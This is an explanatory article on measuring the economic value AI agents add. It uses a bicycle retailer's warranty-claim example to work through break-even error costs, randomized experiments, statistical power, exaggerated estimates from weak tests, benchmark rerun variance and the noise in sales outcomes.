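# Statistical power and test length in measuring the value AI agents add

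## What value added means and how an experiment measures it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, find buyers and trade. Whether an agent leaves a company better off depends partly on how the same work would have gone without it, which nobody can observe.

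The value an agent adds is the outcome with the agent minus the outcome there would have been without it, after all costs. The outcome can be any quantity the company cares about, such as minutes per task, sales per customer or errors per thousand tasks. A company cannot observe the same month both with and without the agent, so it has to estimate what would have happened without it, and the most dependable way to do so is an experiment.

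Suppose a bicycle retailer handles warranty claims. For each claim, a worker looks up the order, studies the customer's photographs, decides whether to pay, and writes back, which takes the worker 40 minutes on average. The retailer then buys an AI support agent that looks up the order, proposes a decision, and drafts the reply. The worker checks and sends it, and the worker's average time per claim falls to 22 minutes. A minute of a worker's time costs the retailer 50 cents, and the agent costs $1.50 per claim in fees and upkeep.

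Some claims go out with an error that nobody notices until later, such as a refusal to a customer whose warranty was still good. Workers without the agent let through 5 of these errors per 100 claims, and workers with the agent let through 8. Weeks later, each error costs the retailer an average of $200 in repeat calls, refunds and lost customers.

| Average cost per claim | Without the agent | With the agent |
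|---|---|---|
| Worker's time | $20.00 | $11.00 |
| Agent's fees and upkeep | $0.00 | $1.50 |
| Undetected errors, paid for later | $10.00 | $16.00 |
| Total | $30.00 | $28.50 |

The agent adds $1.50 per claim. A manager who looked only at the clock would have reported $9.

### Figures that resemble value added

A benchmark score measures how well a model does on a fixed set of test tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, Epoch AI, 2026) reviews three benchmarks whose makers chose tasks for their economic value. In all three, the model receives one set of instructions, works alone and submits its files without asking the client questions. Brand and Burnham expect models with higher scores to be more useful, though mostly on isolated tasks rather than whole jobs.

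Epoch has since tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave the leading models an average score of 65% against the standards Epoch applies to people. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that top Epoch's capabilities index, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

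A task success rate comes closer to measuring real work but still leaves out the subtraction that value added requires. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of real freelance projects on which human judges rate an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%. To profit from that 15.8%, a client must first find out which projects are in it, and the rate does not include the time this takes.

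Checking an AI's draft can take much longer than producing it. OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of office work, roughly a hundred times faster than experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recalculated the speedup with checking included. An expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, and GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If every draft were perfect, the speedup would be 404 / (4.5 + 109), or about 3.6 times. If the expert had to redo from scratch the 61% of drafts that did not beat the expert's own work, the speedup would be 1.12 times.

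Usage, meaning how many workers open the tool and how often, measures input rather than value added. If an undetected error cost $300 instead of $200, the retailer could pass every claim through its agent and lose money on each one. The hours users say they saved are also a weak guide, because users seldom hear about errors that surface later and they misjudge even their own time. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developers were wrong about their own speedup by about 40 percentage points.

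### The price of an undetected error

Lijo describes two ways of counting saved time. The "stopwatch view" goes by the minutes on the clock alone. The "ledger view" is a comparison of the whole job done with the tool and the whole job done without it, up to the point where someone uses the result. On the ledger view minutes and errors belong together, and one number joins them, the break-even cost of an undetected error. It is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. With 18 minutes saved and 3 extra errors per 100 tasks, it comes to

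18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes.

The agent adds value if an error takes less than 600 minutes of work to fix, and loses value if it takes more. For the retailer, 600 minutes are worth $300. Subtracting the agent's fee from the saving lowers the break-even cost to ($9.00 − $1.50) / 0.03 = $250, only $50 above the $200 that an error actually costs. Nobody has to agree on the price of an error before calculating the break-even, and each company can then compare it with what an error would cost them.

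Suppose one of the retailer's workers stops comparing the agent's drafts with the order records. This worker needs 14 minutes per claim instead of 22, which makes them the fastest in the department, but lets through 18 errors per 100 claims instead of 8. The 8 minutes saved are worth $4 per claim, while the additional errors cost $20 per claim, which the retailer pays later through another department. The full cost of a claim is now $44.50, compared with $30 by hand.

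There is some evidence that this happens outside invented examples. Lijo had an AI model review short financial briefs, 30% of which contained one wrong figure. When the model was given the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up about 7 fewer of the 9 figures and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs. Using the time values in those instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes downstream. This was one model with planted errors, so it is weak evidence about people. In an experiment with human consultants, on a task chosen because AI handled it badly, those with the AI were also faster and more often wrong. Lijo puts the break-even there at about 48 minutes lost per wrong answer, slightly more than the task took by hand.

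This arithmetic requires a count of the errors. An auditor has to examine finished work done with and without the agent, and must not know which is which.

### Random assignment and the control group

So far we have assumed the figures of 40 minutes without the agent and 22 with it, but have not said how to measure them. Comparing claims on which workers used the agent with claims on which they did not can give a badly wrong answer, because workers may choose to use it on easier claims. Suppose half the claims are easy and take 20 minutes by hand, half are hard and take 60, and the agent saves no time. If workers use it only on the easy claims, claims with the agent average 20 minutes and claims without it average 60, so the agent appears to save 40 minutes. Comparing this month with the agent to last month without it has a similar weakness, because the season and the staff change too.

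Random assignment separates the agent's effect from differences between claims. A random number decides, claim by claim, whether the worker may use the agent. The claims handled without it form the control group, which shows what would have happened without the agent. Since the random number has no connection with how hard a claim is, or with any other feature of it, both groups receive about the same mix of claims, even on features nobody recorded. Any difference in results beyond chance then comes from the agent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework of 33 guidelines, lists problems that can undermine this comparison, including control workers who use AI without permission and models that change during the study.

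Workers do not always use the agent when they are allowed to. Suppose the retailer assigns it to 200 claims, and workers use it on 160 of them, saving 22.5 minutes each time. The average saving over all 200 claims is 160 × 22.5 / 200 = 18 minutes, which is the effect the experiment supports. Dropping the other 40 claims would reintroduce selection bias, because workers chose which claims to do without the agent, perhaps the harder ones.

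Such an experiment also measures only averages. A worker handles each claim once, with or without the agent, so the experiment can't show how much the agent saved on a particular claim. In METR's trial, 16 developers worked on 246 coding tasks, and Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of those tasks or as many as 82%.

The result also depends on which average a report uses. Suppose a short claim takes 10 minutes by hand and 15 with the agent, and a long one takes 100 by hand and 70 with the agent. The average of the two percentage changes, +50% and −30%, is a slowdown of 10%, but total time falls by 23%, from 110 minutes to 85. The retailer pays for the total time. In METR's trial, both measures showed a slowdown, as AI made the typical task 19% longer and added 24% to total hours.

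### Two meanings of "horizon"

An experiment also needs a measurement window, or horizon, the period over which the company counts outcomes. Suppose the retailer finds 1 of the 3 extra errors per 100 claims within 30 days and the other 2 between days 31 and 90. It would measure the agent's value added as $5.50 per claim with a 30-day window and $1.50 with a 90-day window.

METR uses almost the same word for something else. The 50% time horizon that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. They timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* grows:

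chance of success = σ(β (log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. The chance of success is exactly 50% at *t* = *h* and, with β = 1 and natural logarithms, one in three for a task twice as long. The horizon therefore describes how difficult a task the AI can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it is not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

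These horizons have grown quickly. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A news report on it, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), puts the horizon of recent models at about a human work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But the horizon is a poor measure of value added. METR (2026) warns that people cannot necessarily hand over all tasks shorter than a model's horizon, since some are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. An agent with a week-long horizon could still lose money on 40-minute warranty claims, and a test might need a three-month window to detect the loss.

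### Standard error and confidence interval

Two groups of claims will differ a little even if the agent does nothing, because claims vary. The standard deviation measures how much they vary. For example, five claims that take 10, 10, 40, 70 and 70 minutes have a mean of 40, and four of them are 30 minutes away from it. The squared distances add up to 3,600. Dividing by 4, one fewer than the number of claims, gives 900, and the square root of 900 gives a standard deviation of 30 minutes.

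The standard error is how far an estimate typically lies from the true value because of chance. Suppose the retailer runs its test on 400 claims, 200 in each group, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes in both. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

√(30²/200 + 30²/200) = √9 = 3 minutes.

Halving the standard error would take four times as many claims. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so for a measured saving of 18 minutes it runs from 12.1 to 23.9 minutes. If the retailer repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true saving.

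In METR's trial, the estimate on the logarithmic scale is 0.172 with a standard error of 0.080. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.015 to 0.329, which corresponds to a slowdown of between 2% and 39%. That interval is slightly too narrow because the trial had only 16 developers. When Lijo reanalyzed the same data with a method better suited to so few people, the interval widened until it just included zero.

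The retailer's test settles the question of minutes. Errors are another matter. Of the 200 control claims 10 contained an undetected error, and of the 200 with the agent 16 did, a difference of 3 per 100. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.08 × 0.92/200) ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5 errors per 100 claims, and the 95% interval runs from 1.8 fewer errors per 100 to 7.8 more. The test has little statistical power here, that is, little chance of detecting a real difference of this size. At $200 an error, and with the time saving taken as exact, the interval stretches from a gain of about $11 per claim to a loss of about $8.

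## Statistical power and the smallest detectable effect

The retailer's test of 400 warranty claims had little power to detect the 3 extra errors per 100 claims that the agent causes. A test's statistical power is the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size. The retailer can calculate this chance before the first claim comes in.

The usual test for an effect starts by assuming that the agent makes no difference, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. Under that assumption, chance alone would put the measured difference between the two groups more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction, only 5% of the time. An estimate beyond that threshold is statistically significant, and the 5% is the significance level. For the error rate, the standard error was just under 2.5 per 100 claims, so the threshold is 4.8 extra errors per 100. The true difference is only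 3, so the retailer gets a significant result only when chance adds at least another 1.8. That happens in about 23% of tests this size, and the retailer would miss the real increase in errors in the other 77%.

### The sample size for two equal groups

Suppose each group has *n* claims, the outcome has a standard deviation of σ in both, and the true effect is δ. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

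SE = √(σ²/*n* + σ²/*n*) = σ√(2/*n*).

If the retailer ran the test many times, the estimates would scatter around δ in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one SE. By convention, most experimenters aim for 80% power, which means that 80% of those estimates should land beyond the line at 1.96 SE. In a bell curve, 80% of the area lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the center. The center therefore has to sit 0.84 SE above the line:

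δ = 1.96 SE + 0.84 SE = 2.8 SE.

Replacing SE with σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives the number per group:

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² = 15.7 σ²/δ² ≈ 16 σ²/δ².

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 2 comes from comparing two noisy groups, the 1.96 from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) uses the same derivation for A/B tests, the randomized experiments in which websites compare two versions of a page. The derivation ignores the tiny chance of a significant result in the wrong direction.

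Dividing both σ and δ by the mean of the outcome makes the formula easier to use. The standard deviation divided by the mean is the coefficient of variation, a measure of how noisy an outcome is, and δ divided by the mean is the relative effect. Then

*n* ≈ 16 × (coefficient of variation / relative effect)².

The retailer's claims take 40 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 30, so the coefficient of variation is 0.75. Detecting a 10% saving requires 16 × (0.75/0.10)² = 900 claims per group. Detecting the actual saving of 45% requires only about 45 claims per group, so 200 per group was more than enough to detect the saving in minutes.

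The table gives the number per group at 80% power and 5% significance. It uses the unrounded factor of 15.7 and keeps two significant figures.

| Coefficient of variation | 1% effect | 5% effect | 10% effect | 20% effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160,000 | 6,300 | 1,600 | 390 |
| 3 | 1,400,000 | 57,000 | 14,000 | 3,500 |
| 10 | 16,000,000 | 630,000 | 160,000 | 39,000 |

The required sample size depends on the squares of the noise and the effect to be detected, so doubling the noise or halving the effect quadruples it. These sample sizes are minimums, because they assume that the observations are independent and that the company looks at the result only once, at the end. Claims from the same worker resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent claims.

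For an outcome that is either yes or no, such as whether the agent completes a task, the noise follows from the rate itself. A rate *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the two groups have slightly different variances because their rates differ:

*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Telling a success rate of 70% from one of 75% requires 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 tasks per group.

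| Rates to tell apart | Number per group |
|---|---|
| 70% and 71% | 33,000 |
| 70% and 72% | 8,100 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,200 |
| 5% and 8% | 1,060 |

The same relative change takes more tasks to detect when the event is rare. Detecting a rise of one-fifth in a 70% success rate, to 84%, takes about 140 tasks per group, while detecting a rise of one-fifth in a 5% error rate, to 6%, takes 8,200. The retailer used 200 claims per group but needed about 1,060 to have a good chance of detecting the extra errors.

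These figures assume two groups of equal size. A cautious company may prefer to give the agent to 10% of its customers and keep 90% as the control group, but that split needs about 2.8 times as many customers in total as an even one. It can also produce more false alarms. Kohavi and colleagues simulated comparisons with no true effect on an outcome like nights booked on a travel site, where most users book none and a few book many. With 10% of users in each group, a significant fall appeared in 2.35% of simulations, close to the expected 2.5%. With 10% in one group and 90% in the control group, it appeared in 5.4%.

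### Choosing the minimum detectable effect

A company often cannot choose its sample size because it has only so many claims or customers. It can instead solve the formula for the smallest true effect that the test would detect with 80% power. This minimum detectable effect equals 2.8 standard errors, or about 4σ/√*n*.

For the retailer's 400 claims, the minimum detectable effect is 8.4 minutes for time and 6.9 errors per 100 claims. The agent saves $7.50 per claim after its fee and an undetected error costs $200, so the agent starts to lose money at 3.75 extra errors per 100 claims. At 6.9 extra errors per 100 claims, it would lose about $6.30 per claim. The retailer's test can reliably detect a loss that large, but it would usually miss a loss of a dollar or two per claim.

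Effects smaller than the minimum detectable effect still come out significant sometimes, as with the 23% chance of detecting 3 extra errors. An estimate is significant once it passes 4.8, even if it falls short of the minimum detectable effect of 6.9.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that a company design its test to detect the smallest change that would alter its decision, and write that change down before any results arrive so that nobody can redefine a win afterward. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn that this can produce tests that are too small, because the product's real effect may be smaller than the effect the company would care about. They prefer to start from outside evidence about how large such effects usually are.

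Online changes usually have small effects. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that effects in thousands of Microsoft experiments rarely exceeded 0.3%. At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search ranking over a year and a half improved conversion by 6% in total, and the average successful one added 0.3%. These were small changes to mature websites. An agent that takes over half of a worker's task could easily have a far larger effect on the time the task takes, but there is much less reason to expect a large effect on what customers buy.

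Jarmak's rule and Gelman and Carlin's are compatible if the company uses them for separate questions. A company that would not pay for a 0.3% gain is not harmed by a test that would miss one. But if the true gain is probably 0.3% and the test can reliably detect only gains of 5% or more, any significant result will be misleading, as the arithmetic below shows.

Stricter standards require more observations. Raising the power to 90% increases the factor from 16 to 21. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for novel claims about AI, which at 80% power raises the sample by about 70%. The company also has to know its standard deviation, which it can usually get from past records. Where there are none, Jarmak suggests running a pilot and then adding a margin to the calculated sample, since a small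 pilot can understate the noise.

### Significance level, p-value and practical importance

At a 5% significance level, an agent that has no effect will produce a false alarm in one test out of twenty, whatever the sample size. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect, and it depends on the size of that effect. A test with 80% power to detect a 20% saving has only 29% power to detect a 10% saving.

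Experimenters choose both before the test and calculate the p-value afterward. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. For the retailer's errors it is 0.22. Reading this as a 22% probability that the agent makes no difference is a mistake, because the calculation assumes no difference and does not measure how likely that is. Kohavi and colleagues found versions of this mistake in books on A/B testing and in the documentation of a company that sells testing software.

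The probability that a significant result is false depends on how often the tested ideas work. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer put the success rate of tested changes at about 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes, of which 100 really help. At 80% power, 80 of those 100 show a significant gain. About 22 of the 900 useless changes (2.5%) also show one by chance, so 22% of the 102 apparent successes are false. At 20% power, only 20 useful changes show a significant gain, along with the same 22 useless ones, and more than half of the apparent successes are false. Low power therefore makes a test more likely to miss real effects and makes its significant results less believable.

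Statistical significance does not determine practical importance, which depends on money. If the retailer tested a different agent on a million claims per group, a saving of 12 seconds per claim would be almost five standard errors from zero, which is highly significant. But those 12 seconds are worth 10 cents, and the agent costs $1.50. In the retailer's actual test, the 3 extra errors per 100 claims cost $6 per claim but were not statistically significant.

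### "Not significant" and "no effect"

The p-value of 0.22 shows only that the confidence interval for the agent's effect on errors includes zero. The interval includes effects at which the agent is worth keeping and effects at which it loses money on every claim, so the retailer cannot conclude from this test that the agent does not increase errors.

A result that is not significant can still be informative if the test was large. Kohavi and colleagues compared square buttons with rounded ones on three websites with 7.1 million users in total. Rounding the buttons raised clicks by an estimated 0.21%, with a p-value of 0.08. The implied 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 0.45%. The experiment did not establish that rounding has an effect, but it did establish that any effect is small, while the retailer's error test established neither. The interval is therefore more useful to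 report than whether the result was significant, and under the guidelines for AI trials, researchers should replace the labels "significant" and "non-significant" with exact p-values and intervals.

Calculating "observed power" by putting the observed effect into the power formula is a popular but invalid way to decide whether a disappointing test was too small. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer show that observed power is only the p-value in another form. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to observed power of 50%, and every result that is not significant corresponds to less. Every failed test therefore looks underpowered, including one that failed because the agent does nothing. The 23% power calculated earlier for the retailer is valid only because the example fixes the true error rates. A real company would have to get its assumed effect from somewhere other than the test.

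### How weak tests exaggerate

The 23% of the retailer's tests that detect the extra errors overstate the harm. An estimate has to exceed 4.8 extra errors per 100 claims to be significant, but the true figure is 3. Every significant result in the right direction is therefore at least 60% too high, and the average significant result is 6.3, about twice the true figure.

Most of the time, this test detects no increase in errors, because it does so only when it measures at least 4.8 extra errors per 100 claims. At $200 an error, those cost $9.60 per claim, more than the $7.50 that the agent saves. So whenever the test detects an increase, the retailer will conclude that the agent loses money, by about $5 per claim on average. The retailer will then reject the agent, although it in fact adds $1.50 per claim.

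Gelman and Carlin call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio, or expected type M (magnitude) error. The type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant results with the wrong sign. Both depend only on the ratio of the true effect to the standard error, if the estimates follow a bell curve.

| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
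|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times | almost none |
| 1.96 | 50% | 1.4 times | 0.01% |
| 1.0 | 17% | 2.5 times | 0.9% |
| 0.65 | 10% | 3.7 times | 5% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 7.9 times | 20% |

According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggerated effect sizes become a serious problem when power falls below about 50%, and sign errors when it falls below about 10%.

Suppose the retailer also tries an agent that recommends accessories to visitors, and that it truly raises sales per visitor by 3%. Sales per visitor have a coefficient of variation of 10, and the test has 20,000 visitors in each group. The standard error is then 10 × √(2/20,000), or 10% of average sales, so an estimate is significant only if it is above 19.6% or below −19.6%. If 10,000 retailers ran this test, about 9,400 would find nothing significant, about 485 would find a significant gain, and about 120 would make a sign error by finding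 a significant loss. The average size of the significant results would be 24%, eight times the true effect.

Gelman and Carlin found almost exactly these numbers in a published study. A survey of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Most known influences on a baby's sex change the chance of a girl by about 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a survey that size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large.

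Kohavi and colleagues discuss an online test, shared on an industry website, in which a new page raised the conversion rate by 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. Twelve of the new page's 75 visitors converted, compared with 3 of 82 on the old page. Detecting a 10% improvement on the old page's rate would take 41,642 visitors per group, and a test with about 80 per group has 3% power to detect it.

A similar result prompted the test of rounded buttons on 7.1 million users. An earlier marketing study of 919 visits had reported that rounding raised clicks by 55%. In the three large tests, the increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that even if the true increase had been 2%, the original study would have had 3% power, and a statistically significant gain would have overstated the true increase by a factor of about 28 on average.

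In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) retested four popular website changes, such as rounded buttons, in eight experiments with a median of 2.4 million users. All eight effects were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. Even with this many users, the sites lacked the power to measure revenue per user or purchases within a practical time, so the team measured clicks and items added to the cart instead.

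This selection effect is called the "winner's curse", and it adds up across a company's tests. Suppose a company tries thirty agents in thirty small tests, deploys the ones with significant gains and adds up their measured gains for the annual report. The total will be too high, because the company chose agents with large estimates. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, analyzes this bias for new product features and finds that it shrinks as power rises.

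Some statisticians object to Gelman and Carlin's measures, though not to the warning behind them. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, argues that the sign error rate is an ordinary false positive rate renamed, calculated as if an effect of exactly zero were impossible. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing against a minimum effect that matters, and either correcting inflated estimates for bias or reporting the smallest estimate that could have been significant. A company can follow the last suggestion without guessing the true effect. Before the test, the retailer could have calculated that only 4.8 or more extra errors would count as significant, seen that this is above the 3.75 at which the agent breaks even, and collected more claims.

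### Rerunning a benchmark

Companies often compare agents on a benchmark before trying them on customers, and there the same formula calls for surprisingly little testing. An agent rarely does a task the same way twice, so its score varies between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by running three models, each in two software setups and at two settings of the model's randomness, ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation of the score from run to run was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. Even with the randomness setting at zero, runs diverged within the first 1% of their length, and small early differences sometimes determined whether the agent solved the task.

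With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes 15.7 × (1.5/2)², or 9 runs of each agent. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs of each. Most published scores come from a single run, and a comparison of two single runs has a minimum detectable effect of about 6 points. If the true gain is 2 points, that comparison would detect it about one time in six.

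In a smaller example from Jarmak, one configuration of a coding agent beat another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks. After three runs of each, the lead was 0.0035 and the confidence interval included zero. Most of the original lead had come from one task, on which the losing configuration happened to score unusually low.

Nine runs are few, but they are enough because each run's score is already an average over 500 tasks, and every run uses the same 500. Differences in difficulty between tasks therefore mostly cancel out. For an agent that solves 35% of tasks, scores would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points if each run drew 500 new tasks, compared with 1.5 points when the tasks stay the same. More reruns give a more precise estimate of how well the agent does on those 500 tasks, but no information about how it would do on others.

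A company measuring sales cannot repeat the same month with the same customers, as a benchmark can repeat its tasks, and each customer is a single observation whose spending depends mostly on things other than the agent. On a benchmark, nine runs of each agent are enough to detect a gain of 2 points for an agent that solves 35% of tasks, a relative improvement of about 6%. If sales per customer have a coefficient of variation of 10, detecting the same relative improvement takes roughly 480,000 customers in each group.

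## Why effects on sales and profit are hard to detect

Retail sales over a few weeks typically have a coefficient of variation of 10. This figure comes from research on online advertising, where companies have tried to measure small effects on purchases for much longer than they have with AI agents.

Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and brokerages randomly chose who would see their ads. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached millions of people. Return on investment is the profit the ads generate, after their cost, as a percentage of that cost. In the median experiment, its confidence interval was more than 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser could test an ad on a million people and still not know whether it had lost 50% or gained 50% on its spending.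 Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks, where a person-week is one person observed for one week.

### The argument from advertising

Ads are cheap, so even a tiny effect pays for them. Lewis and Rao's *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), an earlier version of the article, gives the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 of profit for each purchase it causes. The ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy.

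In the 19 experiments with retailers, the median campaign cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25% return, it had to bring in 17.5 cents of gross profit per person. Lewis and Rao assume that half of each dollar of sales is gross profit, so the campaign needed 35 cents of extra sales per person.

Ordinary shopping hides an effect that small. The people in the median campaign spent $7 on average with that retailer over about two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75. The standard deviation is so large because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. If a share *p* of people buy, and the coefficient of variation of spending among the buyers is *b*, then across everyone

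(coefficient of variation)² = (1 + *b*²)/*p* − 1.

If 1% of people buy and every buyer spends the same amount, the coefficient of variation of spending per person is about 10. Lewis and Rao suppose that 3% of people buy a given manufacturer's car in a year, or 0.25% in a month, so the monthly figure rises to about 20 even if every car has the same price.

Detecting a 35-cent effect against a standard deviation of $75 at 80% power takes about 720,000 people per group by the usual formula, 15.7 × (75/0.35)². Lewis and Rao use a more lenient test that looks only for gains. They calculate that the advertiser would detect the effect about 95% of the time with 2 million people split evenly, but would miss it 74% of the time with 200,000, even though the campaign is earning a healthy return.

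Even the larger test shows only whether the ads had any effect on sales, while the advertiser wants to know whether they were profitable. This campaign breaks even at 28 cents of extra sales per person and earns a 25% return at 35 cents. Because the 7-cent difference is a fifth of 35 cents, telling a 25% return from breaking even takes 25 times as many people, about 18 million per group.

A low cost per person also makes the return harder to measure. The standard error of the return is the standard error of sales per person, multiplied by the gross margin and divided by the cost per person. With 2 million people and a cost of 14 cents per person, the standard error of sales is 10.6 cents per person, so the standard error of the return is 0.5 × 10.6 / 14, or 38 percentage points. At three times the cost per person, the standard error of the return would have been 13 points. One retailer in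 the study ran a campaign at 11 cents per person and a later one at 39 cents, and the standard error of the return fell from 57 points to 15.

Ten of the 25 experiments had about 90% power or more to distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect. Three had enough power to distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and the median experiment would have needed nine times as many people to do so. None could distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to do that, and the most powerful one 7 times larger.

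Bigger advertisers have this problem too, because their sales vary more in dollars while the extra sales they need to break even on a given campaign stay the same. Lewis and Rao imagine a Super Bowl commercial shown to a random half of 100 million viewers at half the usual price. A company would need annual revenue of at least $2.1 billion to afford it, but a company with a 50% margin and revenue above $3.5 billion could not tell a 10% return from breaking even.

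Lewis and Rao point out that these results may not apply to small firms or new products. The difficulty has persisted for large advertisers. *Inferno* (Johnson, 2023), a guide to experiments with display ads, still describes the effects as tiny and large experiments as necessary.

### Cheap agents and expensive ones

The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that costs little per customer. Suppose the bicycle retailer's agent that recommends accessories truly raises sales per visitor by 3%. Visitors spend $4 on average, with a standard deviation of $40, and half of that is gross profit. One visitor in ten uses the agent and a conversation costs 30 cents, so the agent costs 3 cents per visitor. It adds 12 cents of sales and 6 cents of gross profit per visitor, twice what it costs. The retailer needs 1.7 million visitors per group to detect that the agent has any effect, and 7 million per group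 to show that it does better than break even.

If the agent cost 40 cents per visitor, it would have to raise sales by 20% to pay for itself, and a test with 39,000 visitors per group could detect an effect of that size. A company can therefore evaluate an expensive agent with a fairly small test, but a cheap agent may be an excellent investment without the company ever being able to confirm it.

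An agent can also lose more money than an ad. Lewis and Rao's worst case for an ad is that nobody notices it and the advertiser loses what it paid. An agent talks to people who were about to buy something, and it can put them off. If the accessories agent lowered sales by 3%, the retailer would lose 6 cents of gross profit per visitor on top of the 3-cent fee. The total loss would be 9 cents per visitor, three times the fee, and a test with 20,000 visitors per group would almost never detect it.

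This argument is much weaker for outcomes such as working time than for sales and profit. Detecting the same percentage change takes (10/0.75)², or about 180, times as many observations for sales as for minutes spent on warranty claims.

### Five tests at an online retailer

The best public data on whether sales are as noisy in tests of AI come from a large online marketplace that sells across borders. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied seven randomized experiments that it ran between September 2023 and June 2024, and had detailed sales data for five:

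- A chatbot answered questions from shoppers before they bought. The control group got an automatic message that no service was available.
- A language model interpreted and translated search queries in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, where the old system translated them word by word.
- The model added written product descriptions to the ones people had produced.
- It wrote marketing messages for customers' phones.
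- It rewrote the titles of products advertised on Google. Here the marketplace randomized products instead of customers.

Only the chatbot is an agent in the full sense. The other four use a model for a single step, but their sales figures are still a good guide to noise, because the noise comes mainly from the shoppers.

Fang and colleagues do not report minimum detectable effects, but these can be calculated from their standard deviations and group sizes, as 2.8 times the standard error of a plain comparison between the two groups. The table shows them as a percentage of the control group's sales, next to the paper's estimated effects.

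| Application | Units per group | Share who bought | Coefficient of variation of sales | Minimum detectable effect | Estimated effect on sales (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales chatbot | 15,000 and 29,000 | 7% | 5 | 16% | +16.3% (+5% to +28%) |
| Search queries | 920,000 | 9% | 10 | 4% | +2.9% (+0.1% to +5.7%) |
| Product descriptions | 2.4 million | 4% | 9 | 2.3% | +2.1% (+0.4% to +3.7%) |
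| Phone messages | 6.9 million | 0.16% | 59 | 9% | +1.6% (−5% to +8%) |
| Google ad titles | 620,000 products | 0.4% | 23 | 11% | −4.5% (−12% to +3%) |

For search queries and product descriptions, the coefficient of variation is close to the 10 that Lewis and Rao found. For the chatbot it is half that, because the experiment included only people who had asked about a product, and 7% of them bought something. For the phone messages it is 59, because almost nobody buys on the day a message arrives. The phone-message experiment was the largest of the five, with 13.7 million people, but it could detect only effects of 9% or more. Detecting a true gain of 1.6% on a single day would take about 217 million people per group.

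Profit is also noisy in trading. *The Price of Thought* (2026) compared AI trading agents that used different amounts of reasoning. The smallest difference its comparisons could reliably detect ranged from about 0.06% to 0.19% per day. A difference of 0.1% per day adds up to roughly 25% over a year.

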